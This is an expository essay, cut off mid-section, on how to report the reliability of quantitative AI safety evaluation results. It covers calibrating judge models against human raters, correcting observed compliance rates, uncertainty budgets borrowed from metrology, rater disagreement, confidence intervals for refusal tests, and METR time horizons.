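# Reporting the Epistemic Status of Quantitative Claims in AI Safety Research

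## What a reported number leaves unsaid

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and they publish many of the results as numbers. Examples include the share of harmful requests a model refuses and a score for how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. Academic groups and government institutes publish similar figures. The epistemic status of a figure is what anyone knows about how far to rely on it, and why. Papers and company reports often leave this out, so a figure from a carefully checked test can look the same in print as one from a quick trial.

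The models at issue are mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. New York's law on them covers general-purpose ("foundation") models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, as the blog Bot Mutiny reported in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A developer usually releases a frontier model with a system card, which describes that model's tests. It may also publish a risk report from time to time, covering the danger from all its models and the safeguards around them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first risk report under its current safety policy in 2026.

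Suppose a developer tests a model before release by sending it 500 harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a weapon. A judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, flags 20 of the answers as compliant, meaning that the tested model did what the request asked. The developer reports the result as "4%" in the system card. Its rule allows release only if the true rate is below 5%, and it releases the model. Five more flags would have made the reported rate exactly 5%.

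A reader of that system card can check the division but little else, and does not know how accurate the judge is. A judge that misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones can produce a rate of 4% when the true rate is higher or lower. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the invented case. They put 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using an attack designed to overcome refusals, and had eight automated evaluators score the same answers. On Llama-3's answers, one evaluator gave a rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Under a 5% rule, the choice of evaluator would have decided whether Llama-3 passed. The human figure is not definitive either, since it comes from one person applying one written guideline, and Wan and colleagues treat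 it only as a reference point.

A different sample of 500 requests would also have produced a different count. With a sample of this size, random variation in which requests are drawn is enough to move the figure across the 5% threshold.

A reported number may also leave unclear whether the test requests resemble what people with bad intentions type. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing institutes, distinguishes a test with a single trial from users asking the same question in hundreds of different ways. If every rewording had an independent 4% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 of them would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the 98% is only an illustration, but a reader who takes "4%" to mean "rarely works" may badly underestimate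 a persistent attacker's chance of success.

The system card does not show when the staff chose the measure. Judge models often grade on a scale, and someone has to choose the cutoff for failure. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, the same set of grades from 1 to 5 gave a rate of 4.6% with the cutoff at 3, and 1.3% when only the top grade counted. The card would be the same if the developer's staff had compared results under several cutoffs and kept one that gave a rate under 5%. It also does not show whether anyone else got 4%, either by rerunning the same materials or by running a new test of the model.

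### The instrument and the target quantity

In AI evaluation, the measuring instrument is everything that produces the number: the tasks, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the scoring rule, the judge and the analysis. For the 4% figure, that means the 500 requests, the settings under which the model answered, the judge model with its own prompt and cutoff, and the division at the end. Changing any of these changes the instrument, even if the test keeps its name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example. After Anthropic updated its version of a virology test, the older model Mythos 5 scored above Opus 5, by 0.59 to 0.55. On the previous version, Opus 5 had been ahead by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems right, but someone who saw only one version's results could have reported a ranking that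 the other version reversed.

The target quantity is the property that a measurement is meant to determine. Psychologists call it a construct. In metrology, the science of measurement, it is called the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's official vocabulary, defines it in the entry *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". What people measure may differ from what they intended to measure. In JCGM's example, someone who wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C has measured a slightly different length and has to correct for that. The correction is easy because engineers know how much steel expands. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating how often a model complies with real users' requests from how often it complies with 500 listed ones.

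In the invented case, the target quantity itself is unclear. The "true rate" in the release rule could be the share of answers that a careful human would call compliant, whether among these 500, across all requests of the same kind, or across the harmful requests that users will send. Or perhaps the people who wrote the rule cared about how often the model gives someone help that leads to actual harm. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A check for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse, while a human reader may see nothing that could plausibly hurt anyone. Researchers often seem to leave this question open. In Wan and colleagues' review of 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), 23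 give no definition of harmfulness and only five develop their own.

The example so far concerns what a model does when asked, but other tests measure what it is able to do. Their results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the model's abilities through prompts, tools and extra training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. Refusals can also hide an ability, so Anthropic took several of its scores on weapons-related tasks from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, from which it had removed the safeguards.

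Scores for ability matter because of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is much harder to turn into a test than "below 5%". Anthropic writes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

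### Calibrated, validated, exploratory

People tend to describe how dependable a number is by calling it exploratory, calibrated or validated. These terms describe different properties, so a number can do well on one and badly on another. Test development sometimes moves through them in that order, but they are not levels on a single scale.

Calibrating an instrument such as a judge model means comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts, usually from human raters, and establishing how the two relate, including the uncertainty in both. This adapts JCGM's definition from physical measurement, where the reference would be something like a standard weight.

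Validity concerns what people take a score to mean and what they do with it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores, so nobody can validate a test once and for all. The 4% might be good evidence that the new model refuses more often than the previous one on the same requests, but poor evidence about how much misuse will follow its release.

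A result is exploratory if the researchers chose the question, the measure or the analysis while looking at the data, and confirmatory if they fixed the measure and the analysis beforehand.

If the judge in the invented case agrees with human raters on nearly every answer in a test set, it is calibrated, at least for answers like those. But if the test set consists of blunt one-line requests that no serious wrongdoer would send, this agreement is not evidence about real misuse, and the developer has no basis for reading the 4% as a misuse rate. Similarly, if the staff wrote down the requests, the cutoff and the 5% rule a month before the test and kept to them, the result is confirmatory. But the judge's accuracy is still unknown if no one has ever compared it with a human rater.

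A finding can be exploratory even when the judge that scored the data is well calibrated. For example, a researcher who reads through the judge's answers might notice that most of the 20 failures came from requests phrased as fiction. Because the idea came from these data, the researcher needs new requests to test it.

A test can have preset criteria and still be of doubtful validity. Anthropic, for example, defines "low concern" and "high concern" results in advance for a test in which a model designs DNA fragments that could evade screening at gene synthesis companies. But it also writes that it increasingly doubts whether the scores are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work biologically.

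The three are not wholly independent. If nobody knows the judge's error rates, we have reason to doubt that the 4% is a true rate, so missing calibration weakens the case for validity. But neither calibration nor a plan is enough on its own to establish validity.

### Four kinds of number

A further difficulty is that "4%" could be several kinds of thing, and a reader needs different information to judge each.

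In the invented case, the reported number is a test count of 20 flags among 500 answers. Readers can dispute what the count shows about the model, but not the arithmetic. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* about HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. They describe the score by itself as just a tally of prompts passed and failed. Anyone who reads the tally as evidence of a general tendency to refuse needs what they call a warrant, a reason that connects the data to the claim.

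An estimate from a fitted model is a different sort of number, because nobody counted it. ("Model" here means a statistical model, an equation that researchers fit to data.) Stewart and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form with two parameters for each prompt, the probability that AI model *i* passes prompt *j* is

P(*i* passes *j*) = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

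Here *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the prompt, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones, and θᵢ is the AI model's ability, in this case to refuse. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Software fits these values to the whole table of passes and failures, which for HarmBench covered 81 models and 398 prompts. Two AI models with the same tally can get different values of θ, because passing a prompt with a higher *a*ⱼ counts for more. Unlike a tally, θ also depends on the equation being roughly right. Time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, are also estimates of this kind.

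A panel's rating records its members' opinions. Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift, the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting harm, on a scale from 0 ("no useful information" beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Anthropic reports that two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a 0. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so averages of such ratings need careful interpretation. With so few raters, the results also depend a good deal on who sat on the panel.

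Finally, a number can be a personal probability. The head of the safety team might write that she is 90% confident that the true rate is below 5%. The 90% is her judgment, not a measurement, though she may have very good reasons for it, possibly including the test. A single outcome can't show whether she should have said 90% rather than 70%. If she makes many such statements, readers can check whether about nine in ten of the claims she gives 90% turn out to be true. This checks her forecast calibration, which has little to do with calibrating a judge model.

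All four can appear in one document, sometimes as percentages a few lines apart. "A 4% compliance rate" and "a 4% chance that the model has crossed the threshold" look alike, but a mistake in the judge's scoring would affect them quite differently.

### Who relies on these figures

Developers use such figures to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Since 2025 they have also had legal reasons to publish them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports on its models. California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting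 even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations that the state released on November 18, 2026 for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law.

Stanford HAI warned in 2025 that governments and companies were already making high-stakes decisions based on questionable interpretations of test results. The state laws could improve on that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's existing law as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify developers' claims. An official verifying the 4% would probably start by asking what, if anything, the judge model had been compared with.

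## Calibration: checking the instrument against a reference

In the third edition of its metrology vocabulary, JCGM (2012) divides calibration into two steps. The first is to compare the instrument's readings with reference values, and the second is to use that comparison to work out what a future reading means. JCGM adds that people often mistake the first step for all of calibration. A developer who reports that its judge "agrees with human raters 95% of the time" has made the comparison, but readers still can't tell what a measured rate of 4% implies about the true rate.

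Adjustment means changing an instrument so that its readings come out right, which calibration does not do. For a judge model, this could mean rewriting its prompt after it has missed some harmful answers. The developer would then usually have to calibrate the judge again, because the earlier comparison was made with the old prompt. Verification means providing evidence that an instrument meets a stated requirement, such as catching at least 80% of harmful answers. It does not establish whether 80% is enough for the decision at hand.

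### From the kilogram to a laboratory balance

The chain behind an ordinary laboratory balance starts with the definition of the kilogram, which has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant since May 2019. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates the work. According to BIPM (2025), laboratories turn the definition into an actual mass in two main ways. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and others use spheres of very pure silicon, whose atoms they can in effect count.

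The laboratories' results do not yet agree well enough for each laboratory to use its own, so for now everyone uses a consensus value. BIPM reports that the participants' uncertainties in the latest comparison ranged from 12 to 57 micrograms (billionths of a kilogram). According to BIPM, the consensus value in force since 1 March 2026 puts the old international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder, 12 micrograms below one kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. This value is a plain average of the results of three comparisons, and BIPM calls the 20 micrograms an "ad-hoc uncertainty".

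BIPM calibrates the standards of national institutes, which calibrate weights for other laboratories, which calibrate their customers' balances. A result is metrologically traceable if it can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain like this one. NIST, the US national institute, gives mass laboratories model wording for describing the chain, and tells those that choose not to recalibrate early to allow for 34 micrograms at 1 kg in their calculations. Each calibration adds uncertainty. JCGM points out that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake.

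Suppose a technician at the end of the chain puts a 100-gram standard weight on a balance ten times, and the display averages 100.0004 g. If the weight's certificate gives its mass as 100.0000 g, the balance reads 0.4 mg too high at that load, and its owner should subtract 0.4 mg from readings near 100 g. The technician then issues a certificate for the balance that lists the load, the error, its uncertainty and the standard weight used as the reference.

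### The uncertainty budget

*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), which metrologists call the GUM, gives the rules for working out that uncertainty. The technician lists everything that could make the result wrong and expresses each item as a standard deviation, called its standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation calculates this figure from the statistics of repeated readings. A Type B evaluation gets it in any other way, such as from a certificate, published data or experience. The letters do not rank the quality of the figures.

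For the balance, the scatter of the ten readings might give a Type A uncertainty of 0.10 mg. Three Type B uncertainties might be 0.025 mg for the standard weight (from its certificate), 0.03 mg for rounding in the display, and 0.05 mg for drift since the last service. The uncertainty budget is the full list of these uncertainties and how they combine.

If a result *y* comes from inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on through a formula *f*, and the errors in the inputs are independent, the combined standard uncertainty *u*(*y*) follows from

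*u*(*y*)² = Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)² *u*(*x*ᵢ)²

Each term is the squared product of one input's uncertainty and the result's sensitivity to that input. If the errors are correlated, the formula needs further terms. For the balance, every input counts equally, so the technician adds the four squared uncertainties and takes the square root, which gives 0.12 mg. Certificates commonly state twice this figure, 0.24 mg, which covers about 95% of the plausible values if the errors are roughly bell-shaped.

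The world's best kilogram laboratories disagree by 20 micrograms per kilogram, which is 2 micrograms at 100 g. That is less than a hundredth of the uncertainty on this balance's certificate, so it hardly matters to the owner. In AI evaluation, however, the reference is often the least reliable part of the calibration chain.

### Correcting the 4%

Calibrating a judge model requires measuring both kinds of error, through its sensitivity (the share of truly compliant answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of all other answers it does not flag). Doctors use the same two measures for screening tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method that uses them to estimate how common a disease is when the test is imperfect.

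The reasoning carries over directly to the judge. Its flags consist of the compliant answers that it catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge in the invented case has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6%, which is about 13 compliant answers among the 500. The judge catches ten of them, and its other ten flags are false alarms. If the judge instead has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 1.00, every flag is correct but it misses half of the compliant answers. The true rate is then 8%, and the model that the developer released fails the 5% rule.

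At such low rates, the result depends heavily on specificity. With sensitivity held at 0.80, a specificity of 0.96 gives a corrected rate of zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 20 flags. A specificity of 1.00 gives exactly 5%, which fails if the rate must be below 5%. The two specificities differ by four false alarms per 100 harmless answers.

The GUM's method shows how well the developer would have to know these numbers. Suppose the developer estimated them using 100 answers that people had labeled compliant and 100 they had labeled harmless, and the judge got 80 of the compliant answers and 98 of the harmless ones right.

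| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Contribution to the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate (500 answers) | 4% | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Specificity (100 harmless answers) | 0.98 | 0.014 | 1.7 points |
| Sensitivity (100 compliant answers) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.1 points |
| Errors in the human labels | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Corrected rate | 2.6% | | 2.1 points, without the labels |

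Adding twice the combined uncertainty to 2.6% gives nearly 7%, so even the favourable calibration does not show that the model passes. (Subtracting it gives a negative rate, a sign that the formula is only approximate this close to zero.) The budget also shows the developer where to spend money. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 would cut the combined uncertainty to about 1.3 points, while labelling more compliant answers would barely reduce it. The row of unknowns is a reminder that the human labels may be wrong. Time-horizon estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have more sources of uncertainty.

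The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set and in the real test. JCGM's definition of calibration includes the words "under specified conditions" for this kind of reason. A judge calibrated on obvious compliance may miss a model that refuses in its first sentence and then helps anyway.

### How well judge models agree with people

Studies of judge models often report a single agreement figure instead of sensitivity and specificity. The simplest such figure is the percentage of answers on which the judge and a human give the same verdict, which can mislead badly when violations are rare. If 4% of answers are violations, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human rater 96% of the time. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and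 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Many papers leave this correction out. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers related to the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 give no chance-corrected figure. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failings, so 26 in 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 55 also rated nothing themselves. The count itself looks solid, though, because three language models from different companies coded the same papers independently, and they and Caban largely agreed on which coefficient each paper reported.

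Recent safety-related work reports moderate agreement between judge models and human raters. Most of the figures below come from mental health, where a judge has to assess an answer clinically and cannot just look for a refusal. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.43 to 0.56 between a judge's safety ratings and those of human raters following expert guidelines. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which studies emotional support rather than safety in the narrow sense, reports kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 between two judge models and the average of two experts. On 60 answers that both experts rated, their agreement with each other was 0.80 on whether an answer soothes, 0.69 on whether it reframes the problem and only 0.40 on whether it endorses what the user said. The interval for the last figure runs from 0.04 to 0.64,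 so it is compatible with both almost no agreement and quite good agreement. These results do not show that the judges beat the experts, because averaging two experts' ratings removes some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with.

Caban cites Gurram's measurements from outside mental health, which compare several automatic graders with two human annotators. Agreement with the humans, measured by kappa, was 0.049 for simple text matching, 0.432 for a panel of three language models and 0.567 for a single small model. The two humans reached 0.835 with each other, and adding judges evidently did not raise agreement to that level.

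Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested four judge models that rate how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. Each judge's ratings were consistent over five runs, with agreement of 0.92 to 0.98, and agreement among the four judges was 0.78. But when one of them, GPT-4o, disagreed with clinicians, it most commonly rated a response as having a high potential for harm when the clinicians had rated it as best practice. If a judge errs mainly in this direction, its specificity is low, the raw failure rate is too high, and repeated runs will only reproduce the error.

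A good kappa is not enough to decide on release. In the worked example, the judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98, whose reading of 4% corrects to 2.6%, has a kappa of about 0.61 on the 500 answers. The judge with sensitivity 0.50 and specificity 1.00, whose 4% corrects to 8%, has a kappa of about 0.65. A reader who saw only the kappas would slightly prefer the second judge, which misses a violation of the release rule. Developers who publish agreement figures should therefore also publish the four counts behind them (right and wrong flags, right and wrong passes) so that anyone can apply the correction.

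### Human raters as the reference, and three psychiatrists who disagreed

All of this treats human verdicts as the reference values. Caban suggests minimum levels of agreement between raters: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is deployed. The upper two are Caban's own proposals. Caban cites three psychiatrists whose ratings of chatbot answers fell far short, with an intraclass correlation of 0.087 to 0.295. This coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers rather than differences between raters and noise.

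The figure comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Four models wrote 360 answers to invented mental health messages. Three certified psychiatrists rated each answer on eight factors, using a five-point scale, after spending 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. The range from 0.087 to 0.295 is the spread across the eight factors, not a margin of error. The coefficient was lowest for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits and highest for active listening. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood, the two factors closest to safety. With all factors pooled, it was 0.269. Next to the range, Caban also quotes −0.203 on another coefficient, but in the original that value applies only to the factor about stating limits.

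The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of 0.223 to 0.556, still below what Jafari and colleagues count as good. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention disorders, where the stakes are lower.

Caban takes the result as a sign that the raters' task was too loosely specified. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded instead that each had a coherent but different clinical outlook, with one prioritizing safety, another keeping the user engaged, and the third cultural context. If they are right, a tighter rubric would not remove the disagreement.

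The ratings partly fit both explanations. On stating limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. That could reflect a deep difference about what a chatbot should do, or one rater's rule of thumb that a longer training session would have revealed. The study's coefficient also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, even if all of them rank the answers in the same order. Calibration can correct a steady offset like this, as with the balance that reads 0.4 mg high, but it cannot correct disagreement about which answers are worse. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales. The methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results section treats a high harm score as more harm. This does not affect the coefficients, but it makes the account of the strictest psychiatrist's outlook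 less certain.

The study shows that trained experts with a shared rubric can fail to provide a usable reference on the questions where mistakes are most serious. It cannot show how much psychiatrists in general disagree, because the researchers used three raters and chose them partly for their different backgrounds.

Part of this problem is what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, which comes from the limited detail in the definition of the target quantity. No instrument can reduce the total uncertainty below that level. If "harmful answer" means different things to three competent psychiatrists, a judge model cannot match all of them. The kilogram laboratories also disagree and take an average, but they are all trying to realise the same definition. An average across psychiatrists with different standards may describe a standard that none of them holds. A developer could instead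 calibrate its judge against each expert separately and publish the range. If one expert's labels give a corrected rate of 3% and another's give 7%, the people who wrote the 5% rule have to say whose standard they meant.

### Other possible references

Human completion times are an attractive alternative reference for tests of ability. METR bases its time horizons on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Time, unlike harmfulness, has a unit with an excellent chain of calibrations behind it, but that chain covers only the accuracy of the clock. Completion times also depend partly on who does the task, since an engineer who knows the codebase may finish in a fraction of the time a newcomer needs. Anyone who uses these times as a reference therefore has to specify the people as carefully as the tasks. Completion times don't help with tests of refusal, where how long a person takes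 is irrelevant.

A fixed anchor model avoids the variation between people. The testers keep an old model with unchanged weights and settings, and rerun the test on it whenever they alter the tasks or the judge. If the anchor's score changes by more than random variation would explain, the instrument must have changed. Metrologists call a gradual change in an instrument instrumental drift. A single anchor may not be enough to correct for such changes. When Anthropic updated its virology test, Mythos 5's score rose and Opus 5's fell. The new version would look easier with Mythos 5 as the anchor and harder with Opus 5. The score changes may be noise, but then a correction based on either model would add noise to every later score.

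Nobody knows an anchor model's true rate either, so anchoring makes scores comparable over time without making them accurate. A reference value set by agreement can still be useful. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, and BIPM notes that this gave the prototype's mass an uncertainty of zero. AI evaluators could likewise agree that a certain saved model scores 100 on some scale. But the prototype worked because mass is the same property in every object, and an old model's refusals may have little in common with those of a newer model that fails in subtler ways.

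Researchers come closest to having a true value when they put the fault in a model themselves. They can train a model to comply with a certain kind of request and see whether the test detects that fault. In the invented case, the staff could check the judge more simply by mixing 50 answers they know to be compliant into the 500 and counting how many of the 50 it flags. This would estimate the judge's sensitivity directly.

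The opposite check uses a subject known to lack the property. Chemists run a blank, a sample without the substance they are looking for, to see what the instrument reads in its absence. Caban describes what amounts to a blank for AI agents. On the airline-booking part of τ-bench, a widely used test of agents that deal with customers, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, so a real agent's score of 40% there would be very weak evidence of ability. Running a blank takes so little effort that there seems to be little reason to omit it.

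Planted faults share a weakness with the reference samples used in clinical laboratories, which do not always behave in an instrument as patients' blood does. A model trained to misbehave may do so more crudely than one that picked up the fault by accident, so a judge that catches every planted answer may still miss natural ones. For the 4%, planted answers are probably best used as a quick test to screen out bad judges. Calibration would still need human labels on answers from the model under test. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists disagreed by different amounts, and on different factors, depending on which model had written the answers, so labels for an older model's answers might not be adequate.

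### Whether "calibrated" is the right word

Some researchers want AI evaluation to borrow much more from metrology. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare, and proposes a formal theory of which properties of AI systems people can measure, on what kind of scale, and which comparisons are then meaningful. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) include metrology for risk assessment in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They write that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Better measurement would allow smaller safety margins, because developers would have less uncertainty to cover.

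One objection to the word "calibration" is that it implies too much. A balance is calibrated against a stable object with an agreed unit, and AI evaluation seems to have neither. Perrier supports an AI metrology but gives most of the reasons for doubt. Robustness, alignment and interpretability overlap and lack firm definitions. The lengths of two rods laid end to end add up, but there is little theory for combining or even ordering attributes like these. AI systems also change with further training and behave differently in different contexts, and evaluators have to infer most of what they want to know from indirect signs.

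This objection applies to some kinds of numbers more than others. A compliance rate is a ratio of two counts, which JCGM accepts as a quantity whose unit is the number one. A 0-to-4 rating of uplift has no unit, but neither does Rockwell hardness, which engineers routinely use to grade steel. JCGM classifies Rockwell hardness as an ordinal quantity, meaning that its values show the order of things but not how far apart they are. JCGM also allows the reference for a measurement to be a measurement procedure instead of an object. For AI evaluation, that could be a written labelling guideline together with rules about who applies it and how they settle disagreements.

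The judge's verdict on a single answer is a harder case, because sorting answers into "compliant" and "not compliant" is classification, and metrologists have traditionally used the word "measurement" only for quantities. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition on which national standards bodies could vote until 14 July 2026, keeps the old definition of measurement but adds a chapter on classification, which it calls "examination". The chapter includes entries for "examination calibration" and "examination traceability". If the final edition keeps the chapter, a developer could speak of calibrating a judge in a sense that metrologists recognise.

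So we can use the word "calibration" without a unit, but the lack of a shared reference is a more serious problem. JCGM calls results comparable when they trace back to the same reference, and two developers with different labelling guidelines do not share a reference. Even if each calibrates its judge properly, one developer's 3% might be worse than the other's 4%. BIPM keeps mass measurements consistent across the world's laboratories, but AI evaluation has no equivalent body yet.

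Until it does, "calibrated" means little unless the developer names the reference. JCGM asks anyone who claims traceability to specify the reference and when they used it. For the invented judge, it might be enough to state that in March three trained raters labelled 1,100 answers from the model under test, following a published guideline, and that the judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 when compared with their majority verdict.

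## Error bars: what they cover and what they leave out

Even with a perfect judge, the developer in the invented case would not know the true rate, because it sent the model only 500 of the requests it could have sent. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval and draw it as error bars. The 95% means that if the developer drew many new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The probability that one particular interval contains it also depends on what the person judging it already knew about the model.

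For a rate such as 4%, the Wilson interval is a good choice. It contains every possible true rate *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of requests. These are the true rates under which the observed rate would not be surprising. For 20 flags among 500 requests, the interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%, so the developer cannot rule out a rate above 5%. With 500 requests, the whole interval lies below 5% only if the judge flags 15 answers or fewer. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the developer would need a little over 1,800 requests.

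In the GUM's terms this is a Type A uncertainty, and the judge's errors add to it.

Textbooks often teach a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is misleading when a test finds no failures. With 0 failures in 300 requests, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. The rule of three works better here. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 0 failures in 300 requests, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. A developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure to show in this way that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

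Comparing two models on the same requests is often easier than estimating either model's rate precisely. Suppose the previous model had 30 flags on the same 500 requests. Its interval is 4.2% to 8.4%, which overlaps with the new model's. Suppose also that both models were flagged on 18 requests, only the old one on 12 and only the new one on 2. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 80 tests. The intervals can overlap despite this evidence of a difference because much of the uncertainty in each comes from the choice of requests, which the two models share.

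### Requests that resemble each other

The Wilson interval assumes that the requests are independent, and test sets often are not built that way. Perhaps the staff wrote 50 templates and made 10 variants of each by changing the product, the target or the excuse. A model that complies with one variant is then more likely to comply with the other nine. If each template has *m* variants and the correlation between answers to the same template is *ρ*, the effective sample size is

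*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 500 requests provide about as much information as 135 independent ones. The interval widens to 1.8%–8.8%, but the system card would still report a sample size of 500.

If the developer sent 100 variants of each template instead of 10, the total would rise to 5,000 requests, but the effective sample would grow only from 135 to 163. One request from each of 500 templates would be far more informative. Similarly, if all the variants of a template behave alike, 0 failures in 300 requests from 30 templates is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%, not just 1%.

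Repeated runs of one task can also be redundant. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often an AI either passed every run of a software task or failed every run. If the runs were independent and the success rate depended only on task length, this should have happened in about 60% of the sets of runs, but it happened in 83%. An AI that has failed a task five times will probably fail it a sixth time, so the sixth run adds little information.

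### These questions, or questions like them

Rerunning the test may not tell the developer what it wants to know. Suppose the model always complies with the same 20 requests and always refuses the other 480. Every rerun would give exactly 4%, and after a few reruns the developer could be almost certain of the rate on this list. But it would know no more than before about the rate on similar requests that are not on the list.

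NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. An error bar for benchmark accuracy has to cover only the randomness in the model's answers. An error bar for generalized accuracy is wider because it also has to cover the randomness in which questions were chosen for the test. Readers often cannot tell which of the two error bars a paper reports.

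NIST estimates these quantities with mixed models, which are closely related to the item response equation that Stewart and colleagues fitted to HarmBench. Mixed models treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reports that they can give more precise estimates than plain averages if their assumptions hold. The extra precision comes from pooling all the language models' answers to estimate how hard each question is.

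Generalized accuracy assumes that the questions represent a larger population. This seems especially doubtful for safety tests, because usually nobody has drawn the questions from one. In the invented case, the staff wrote whatever requests came to mind, so their interval of 2.6% to 6.1% applies only to other requests that the same people might have written in the same way.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

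METR's time horizon is a useful example of how much an error bar can miss, because METR has published its data, its code and a detailed account of its own errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR expects the agent to succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, not that the agent can work for two hours.

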